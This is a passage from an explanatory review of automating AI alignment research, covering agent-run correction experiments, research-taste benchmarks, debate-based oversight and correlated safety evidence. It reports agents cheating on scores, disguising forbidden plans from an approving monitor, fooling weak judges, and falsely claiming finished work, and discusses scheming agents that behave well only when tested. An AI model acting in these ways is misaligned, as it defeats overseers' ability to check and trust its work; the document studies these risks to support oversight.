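The average of 6.4 hours should also be read with caution, because it counts reward hacking as zero hours (the agents' first method was already better than nothing). On the four failures where a human idea passed the ability check and scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. For a team of five, that is 43 agent-hours, or about $170 in model fees at the study's estimate of $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs. One eight-hour human proposal cost up to $1,200.

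So the comparison mostly shows that trial and error now takes very few resources. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents have better ideas than people. AI judges rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas.

### Why didn't human directions help?

Assigned starting points helped the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, but Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. On the same failures and models, 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas scored similarly to 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting points.

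Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different direction, whereas Chen and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same human idea, which added no variety. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also tried giving five agents five different human ideas for correcting jailbreaks. Those agents explored more widely at first, but the difference had disappeared after about 20 methods, and the teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead.

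The weak-to-strong directions were also vague, while the human ideas were complete proposals that agents had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues' agents did worse when they started from specific ideas. Something similar may have happened here, with the time agents spent on details that didn't work offsetting the value of a good idea.

The biggest difference is probably in the problems. Researchers have published a great deal on failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks, and every team, with or without a human idea, began by surveying that work. When a well-known approach works, agents lose little by all choosing it. No known method did well on the weak-to-strong problem, so agents lost more by converging on the same approach.

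Luck may also have played a part, because Wen and colleagues compared only one team with directions to one without. When Chen and colleagues tested the components of their own system, repeated runs under identical conditions differed by more than the effects they were trying to measure. Their 60 runs are much better evidence than one pair of teams, but only about failures that people already know how to reduce.

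Steering agents away from obvious methods may sometimes help. In two extra runs, agents could train models only with methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winning method for power seeking did much better in Petri audits than the one from the ordinary run, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, AI monitors read the full record of 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 methods won.

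The agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than in the weak-to-strong experiment. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't use the scores to infer hidden answers.

The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and made the final decision on each suspicious case, so researcher and reviewer may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

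People would struggle to do this checking themselves. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each of Arcadia Impact's runs produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled code submissions, and that researchers who read through them often came away with a wrong impression. The mini-papers should help, since a person can read what a method was supposed to do before looking at any code, but about 150 of them for each failure would still be a lot to read.

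### Where the agents have nothing to improve

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a correction works. A benchmark can show objectively whether a score went up, but people had to choose which benchmarks to trust, after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers from each, and AI judges mark some of the answers. The deception audits show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still behave badly in conversation.

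The researchers also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company that corrected its model early in training would need to know this, since later training might undo the correction.

Slow tests could become a problem too. A team can try 150 methods because each takes half an hour to train and the tests are quick. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and a team testing for those might manage only a handful of attempts in the time it now takes to make hundreds. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so agents can focus on the most promising ones.

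The most important limit is that agents need a way to measure a failure before they can work on reducing it. Some failures are new in the most capable models, and nobody has built a benchmark for them yet. Others seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring, or happen so rarely that an ordinary test would miss them. Chen and colleagues propose a forecasting model that learns from earlier generations of AI systems to predict failures in the next. They also propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, designed so that the model being tested is unlikely to recognise it as a test.

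Such tools would give agents more problems to work on. But somebody would still have to judge whether a new test measures the failure that matters. Agents can raise the score on a test even if it doesn't, and that could produce the unnoticed errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

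## Can AI systems do the alignment research that no benchmark measures?

Chen and colleagues' agents could compare about 150 methods for correcting one failure because benchmarks scored every attempt. Much alignment research has no such benchmark. A team that proposes a new explanation of why models deceive, or argues that a system is safe to release, has to convince people in some other way.

### Two ways to divide the work

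Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results. In the domain he calls "number go up", they only need to see whether a measurement improved. An agent does this kind of work when it gets a chatbot to agree with fewer false statements on a fixed set of questions. In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. One of his examples is the finding that models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways too. No single number measures how good that finding is, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and test what the explanation predicts. In conceptual research, such as working out how a future AI system might escape human control, people have to judge the results by thinking and arguing alone, because no experiment or proof can help them yet.

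The division depends on the available evidence, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its predictions. Questions can also move from one domain to another. Early discussions of deceptive AI were mostly theoretical, but researchers can now test some of the ideas on real models.

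Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of telling good science from bad. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter every part of a model and their experiments run at the speed of computers. He worries most about conceptual research, because philosophers and futurists have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

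Cotton-Barratt divides the work by its purpose instead. Finding which training methods raise scores on an alignment benchmark is empirical research, and deciding what the benchmark should measure is conceptual research. He adds a third type, direct alignment work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

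Cotton-Barratt's category of empirical research covers Carlsmith's first two domains, so it doesn't separate raising a score from working out what an experiment means. Carlsmith has no separate category for direct work, which can be easy or hard to judge. Cotton-Barratt also puts all benchmark design with conceptual research, but by Carlsmith's criterion, designing a sycophancy benchmark could be normal science, since researchers can compare its results with ordinary conversations. A benchmark for scheming would be harder to check without models already known to scheme.

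Whether benchmark design is just another part of empirical research affects how much of the job agents seem to have automated. If it is, automating capability research might automate benchmark design too, as it probably will the rest of empirical research. Cotton-Barratt thinks benchmark design is a different kind of problem, because nothing reliably shows when somebody has chosen the right thing to measure.

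He also describes how agents could do harm by successfully optimising the best available measure of alignment. If people become better at designing sensible training than at measuring how aligned the result is, these agents could produce a less aligned system than developers would get by following their own best guess.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One paper, from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

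For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPUs and access to the web, but not to the original paper. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

They rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Before the runs, the team had surveyed twelve collaborators, who gave a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". Most also expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, but the agents debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, and also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering.

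The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after weak tests, mostly on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

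The agents had useful criticism to work with, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. They responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. However, they reported their failures honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

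The team repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a dataset with real changes in the data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. The study also had no human comparison under the same conditions. The agents fell well short of months of expert work, but a person with six days might have too. More time probably wouldn't have fixed these papers, though, because the agents made little use of the credits and criticism they had.

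Both questions belong to what Carlsmith calls normal science, where experiments can settle the answer. The agents had trouble even with this kind of work, and he worries most about conceptual research.

### Designing experiments and choosing between them

Several other studies from 2026 test parts of research taste separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. The model describes each experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

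A model with a compute multiplier of 2 reaches the same score as the expert in half the GPU time. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. So at least one current model can design experiments better than good human researchers when each experiment gets a quick, reliable score.

Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human experts had worked with the scores visible. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, which is a small version of the benchmark-design problem, but the tests built by Opus 4.5, the older model, often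 predicted the real score poorly.

None of the 540 submissions checked for originality contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined known methods, so the tasks may not have needed anything new.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose what to investigate. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, which other agents tried to run. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. AI reviewers judged that 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

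The agents were worse at choosing between their own proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment they had written down first. AI systems also judged the results, so the counts may partly reflect preferences that the models share. Kanke also cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

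### Judging alignment proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments and asked ten safety researchers to score them. Their benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion with a colleague, was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and the other models were not clearly better than chance.

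Some of the models' errors may be easy to correct. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was wrong on most of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

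The researchers' own taste was not a reliable standard either. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 77% applies to pairs selected because someone saw a clear difference. For most pairs of proposals, experts may have no settled opinion for a model to learn.

This matters for training models in research judgement. In one training task in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model plans the best first experiment for an alignment proposal, and Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert who criticises and scores the plan. Opus 4.5 did not clearly beat chance at comparing projects in TASTE. Scoring a plan for one project may be easier, but a model trained on a poor judge's scores could learn to write plans that score well without being good.

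AI judges can also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise sound methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Kanke describes the result as a strong bias towards approval. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It was right not to, but since neither paper it reviewed was good enough to accept, the study doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

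### Predicting what will happen

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Models have become fairly good at this when the question is narrow. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 with access to earlier papers predicted which of two research ideas would perform better. It was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing ideas, well ahead of human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the exact scores of experiments. The models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

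Broader predictions are much harder for AI systems. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism behind a future scientific advance 79% of the time from what amounted to four options. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right only 49% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. Similarly, the agents on the two unpublished papers began with plausible ideas but then misjudged which were worth pursuing.

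### Can many attempts make up for poor taste?

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents lack judgement and creative problem-solving, although some coauthors blame faulty reasoning or a habit of getting locked into one approach. Anthropic hopes that cheap experiments can make up for agents' lack of taste, and adds that agents might even succeed in directions that an expert would have abandoned. In that case, the hard part of alignment research would shift from thinking of good ideas to making sure that the experiments were sound enough to trust.

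More attempts help only if they include the ideas that work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then checked how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 appeared in the proposals. The human level was how well the 2026 papers matched one another, and the models reached 18% of it on average. The models found the problems that people were working on much more often than the methods people used. Even with groups of agents up to 17 times larger, results levelled off far below the human level.

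Ideas with no counterpart in the human research published in 2026 could still be good, but they did worst when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them. Several of the six models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better. The agents also never ran their ideas, whereas Anthropic's argument relies on agents learning from results. Zhong and colleagues therefore provide evidence that variety isn't enough on its own, but not that it would fail when combined with feedback.

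How well that combination works depends on how accurate the feedback is. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas is good, compared with one in fifty of an agent's, and a test passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 expert ideas, 200 good ones and 40 bad ones pass, so 83% of those that pass are good. Of 1,000 agent ideas, 20 good ones and 49 bad ones pass, so only 29% are good. The agent can catch up by repeating the test if the errors are random and each test needs few resources, but repetition doesn't help if the test has a consistent flaw.

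Anthropic's view therefore fits the problems agents have done best on so far, where they get a quick score and can try again. It is less convincing for experiments that take weeks, or for questions where researchers still disagree about what would count as an answer. In those cases, an agent needs taste to decide what to try and when to believe the result.

### Could empirical research automate the rest?

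Carlsmith hopes that automating the easier research will make the harder research easier to automate. If AI systems could do empirical alignment research as well as top human experts, people could have them run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge conceptual work. He suggests several:

- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether a debate between AI systems helps those people notice.
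- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Train a model only on text written before a certain date, and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

These experiments work because somebody already knows the answer, and it is hard to extend them to questions where nobody does. Carlsmith suggests training models on easy problems, testing them on harder ones that people can still check, and using the results to estimate how far to trust them on problems that people can't check. He acknowledges that a scheming model could make this evidence misleading by behaving well only while people can check its work.

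TASTE gives a modest example of what such research can achieve. Its experiment on people found a better way to collect expert judgement. When researchers were strongly confident in a preference after talking to a colleague, their agreement with other researchers rose to 68%. But only 65 of the 353 preferences met that standard, and agreement across all 353 was still about 50%. Better methods can only bring out agreement that already exists among experts.

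Carlsmith's plan also needs AI systems that are as good as top experts at normal science. Agents are already very good at improving a measured score, but the two rejected papers suggest that in mid-2026 they were not yet good enough at the rest of empirical research. Stronger models have come out since then, and repeating the study with new unpublished papers would be a good way to test whether they are good enough.

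People may not need to automate much conceptual research before they have an alignment MVP. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building one requires a lot of empirical work but no major conceptual advance. He expects superintelligence to require more conceptual progress, which the MVP could by then help with. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving alignment, because the system could then work out how to automate other kinds of work and how far to trust the results. Until conceptual research is automated, people would have to do much of it themselves, including the overall safety assessment of the MVP.

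## Can people tell whether the research is right?

Leike's plan assumes that people can recognise good alignment research even when they couldn't have produced it. Checking was the easier part in the weak-to-strong experiment, but it can still be hard. For example, reviewing a safety argument might take a tenth of the effort of writing one, and the reviewer might still misjudge the argument a third of the time.

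Leike also argued that if people can't judge alignment proposals even with AI help, they can't make progress with proposals written by humans either. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human alignment research contains errors nobody notices, but argue that errors in automated research will be harder to find, even if no agent sabotages the work.

### What makes a task hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, experts can verify success and reliably agree on whether it was achieved. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree.

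A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. People can supervise a fuzzy task when their judgement is reliable. For example, nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses well, so they can train and check a model that does it. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are random, but not when they share a blind spot, because they will all make the same mistake.

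An overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, depends on several tasks of this kind. Suppose researchers train a small model to scheme and their detector catches it. Somebody then has to judge how far this result applies to a much more capable agent that nobody trained to scheme, and they can't settle that from the experiment's data alone. People also have to combine many such results into one estimate and decide which lines of research deserve more resources.

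Work that looks clear-cut can involve the same kind of judgement. An agent that searches a model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the report. Almost none of these choices are visible in the final figure.

Capability researchers can check their work more easily because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that even if their benchmarks were misleading, revenue from AI would eventually show whether the systems had become more capable. Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that capability research and other sciences have evaluation problems too, since companies will put a lot of effort into solving them. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late to help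 with alignment.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

The first of the five reasons Bowkis and colleagues give is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a hundred papers contain 80 errors that a reviewer would notice and 20 that a reviewer would miss. If training removes 72 of the noticeable errors and leaves the other 20, then 28 errors remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. The papers have far fewer errors than before, but careful review now catches only 29% of them instead of 80%.

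This example also shows a gap in the argument. In either case, 20 errors remain after review, so training has raised the proportion of errors that survive review, but not their number. For automated research to end up worse, training would also have to create new errors that people miss, for example by rewarding persuasive arguments over correct ones. That is a stronger claim, though quite possible when human approval is the training signal.

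Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer may not think to look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it. It is easy to fix once somebody sees it, but a model might also recognise a test from subtle clues in the writing that a reviewer would never check.

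Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors. A very large body of work makes connections between studies easier to miss and puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly.

The last reason is that a solution for superintelligence may rely on arguments that people can't follow. In that case, Leike's comparison with human proposals would no longer hold, because people would not have produced those arguments. This worry applies to later stages of automation, though, and Leike's argument only requires that the first automated researchers produce work that people can judge.

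Current models produce convincing but false work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But the developers caught these cases, so the figures are evidence that agents will misreport their work, not that people can't tell when they do.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

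Even if every study is sound, people can combine them badly. The following numbers are made up to illustrate how.

Suppose ten studies each test whether a new agent is scheming. A safe agent passes each test with probability 0.9, and a scheming agent with probability 0.3. Before the tests, the agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming. It then passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, each pass triples the odds that the agent is safe. Ten passes multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that it is scheming.

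Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is false. If it is, a scheming agent passes each study as easily as a safe one does, with probability 0.9. The calculation becomes:

P(passes all ten | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

P(passes all ten | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(scheming | passes all ten) = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.349) ≈ 9%

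The chance of scheming is more than 5,000 times what it seemed, although nobody made a mistake in any single study. More studies of the same kind barely lower it, from 9.4% after five to 9.1% after ten, and no number of them can bring it below one in eleven. One extra study that has the same pass rates but doesn't rely on the theory would lower it to about 3%.

So a different kind of evidence is far more useful than more of the same kind, but an automated workforce will find it much easier to produce more of the same. People also have to know that the shared assumption exists. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them look related. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

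To get round this, an agent could choose a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one participant described building an interface that shows which studies share a dataset or an assumption, so that people can discount them together. The participant hadn't yet found a version they wanted to use.

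Another reader compared the problem to pricing mortgage-backed investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how often loans would fail together using data from years when house prices only rose. Each model looked right on its own, but the combined estimate was disastrously wrong once prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the framing. The calculation above has the same weakness, since it can include only doubts someone has already thought of.

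### Would people really be so trusting?

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people usually discount work they have delegated to someone they trust less than themselves. If reviewers know that AI-generated research contains hidden flaws, they might give millions of good-looking AI papers only as much weight as thousands of human ones. The main problem would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence.

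This is a good objection to the idea that reviewers would take each result at face value. In the example, a sceptical reader might put the chance of a shared flaw at 30% instead of 10%. No number of similar studies could then bring the chance of scheming below 23%, and a careful developer would not deploy the agent. The plan would stall, which is much safer than deploying a misaligned system but still leaves the developer without a solution. This outcome also depends on the reader discounting the results by roughly the right amount, and that amount is a fuzzy judgement.

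An engineer who tests robots and other physical AI systems made a different objection. Testing teams in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests cover, and turn each failure they find into a routine check. The engineer thinks these methods make one large part of the problem easier to supervise: whether a system behaves acceptably across many situations. They wouldn't help with correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment. The engineer suggests that the remaining difficulty is mostly in cases where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

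That would be useful progress on ordinary misbehaviour. But an overall safety assessment is supposed to determine whether the next agent is scheming, and a scheming agent is the kind most likely to behave differently when tested. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, but they can't assume the same about the agent being assessed.

### Mistakes that surface too late

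Scientists have often been wrong as a group. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 persuaded them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that science progresses despite poor judgement, because researchers can build on an idea, see it fail and try another. This process works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

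People may discover a mistake in alignment research only when a misaligned agent they have deployed does serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to perform well the first time on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

This argument seems too strong for the early stages. As the paper acknowledges, today's models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways, so researchers can make mistakes about them and recover. The argument fully applies only once a deployed agent could do irreversible harm. What researchers learn before then will help only if it still applies to more capable agents.

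### Training on easier tasks

If human approval is unreliable on the tasks that matter, researchers could train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns enough about honesty in AI systems to design a better test.

An agent trained this way might instead become very good at predicting the results of bad tests. Bowkis and colleagues add that directly measuring whether the skill has carried over requires a way to judge the harder task, which researchers lacked to begin with. They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict whether it will carry over, or find a better way to judge the harder task.

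Carlsmith is more hopeful about the first. He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People often rely on evaluating the process, for instance when they trust a calculator on a sum they have never worked out. He thinks that if researchers can rule out scheming, his proposed tests on harder and harder problems could be extremely powerful, even without much insight into what happens inside the models.

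Geoffrey Irving, Bowkis's coauthor, trusts generalisation less. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. He thinks AI companies are relying on generalisation more than they should.

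### Debate as a judge's aid

Scalable oversight is meant to improve the judgement itself. One method is debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. It is appealing because the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, doesn't have to check everything. If one step in a hundred-step argument is false, the opposing debater can point to it, and the judge only has to settle the dispute about that step.

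Training against a weak judge is otherwise risky. Irving compares it to training a Go program against one fixed, weak opponent. The program learns moves that beat that opponent and loses badly to a strong one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could keep a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a model from Google's Gemini family on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model was rewarded when the judge accepted its solution. It learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model was also trained as a critic and rewarded in that role when the judge rejected the solution. The judge then kept about the same accuracy for much longer, and the model kept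 its gains.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, but that gap was only 4.7 percentage points. Debate's stability is more useful than the extra two points, because developers without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

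The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this, though a critic with a complicated objection may need more. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation probably happens unless researchers restrict the players.

### Do debates help people and AI judges?

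*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experiments covered little-known scientific and technological topics, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

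People chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not raise accuracy further.

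Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers had not given it a false belief, but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. They didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, and the statements being judged were simpler than most research questions.

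More AI judges don't necessarily help, because they can share the same mistakes, just as ten similar studies can. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. In seven-judge panels of copies of one model, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, which were also assigned different personalities.

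A judge may also be too weak to see what is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for AI solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by avoiding the analysis the problem was meant to test. A solution might, for example, find a number by repeatedly halving an interval. Every step is correct, so checking the steps doesn't reveal the shortcut. AI auditors tended to miss such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Auditors from different companies flagged between 26% and 46% of the same 300 solutions.

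*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best. All four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### What debate leaves unsolved

Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' arguments lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can debate for hours. He therefore doubts that we can learn much from current experiments about superintelligent debaters, which presumably wouldn't have this limitation.

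Irving also described a problem that better debaters might not solve. In experiments at OpenAI, people debated the answers to physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know them. One winning strategy was to give a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could say that something was wrong, but the other could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would name it. Irving says that there is still no good solution, and that the same problem could affect any form of scalable oversight.

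Bowkis and colleagues have further doubts about using debate for overall safety assessments. One is that the smaller questions a debate breaks the problem into may be fuzzy too. If a debate comes down to how much one experiment shows about a future agent, the judge has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Breaking up the problem still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

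They also question whether the answers can be put back together correctly. Debate treats a claim as a chain of reasoning in which the conclusion follows if every step holds, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. In the earlier example, a judge could get all ten studies right and still arrive at 0.002% instead of 9%. A good critic might point out the shared theory, but the judge would then have to decide how likely it was to be false.

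They propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another agent can predict the conclusions of the whole body from them. People would have less to read and combine, but an error shared by all the original papers would probably remain in the new studies. They also suggest testing human review directly by having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Developers could then estimate how many errors their reviewers miss, at least among the kinds the first team thought to plant.

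Irving has since cofounded Sequent, a nonprofit now called Resolution, which plans to automate mathematical theory alongside experiments. A computer can check a formal proof without relying on anyone's judgement, so a false result would have to get past both a proof and an experiment. The proofs would be about simplified models of AI training, and people would still have to judge how well those models resemble real training. The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the agents are not scheming.

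## How capable must the system be, and can it be trusted at that level?

Even honest agents can make mistakes that nobody notices. A developer also has to decide how capable an automated alignment researcher needs to be, and whether a system that capable would work honestly. These questions are connected because the abilities that make an agent good at alignment research could also help it deceive the people who check its work.

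### How much ability is enough?

The least demanding proposals require a system that can help with parts of the work without being an expert at everything. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues wrote that "narrower" systems would be enough, provided they reached human level in the fields that matter for alignment research. They expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that systems below human level would probably double researchers' productivity at best, partly because alignment draws on so many fields, from philosophy to machine learning.

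Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, puts numbers on Leike's point that the work left to people sets the pace. If agents do a share p of the work instantly, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

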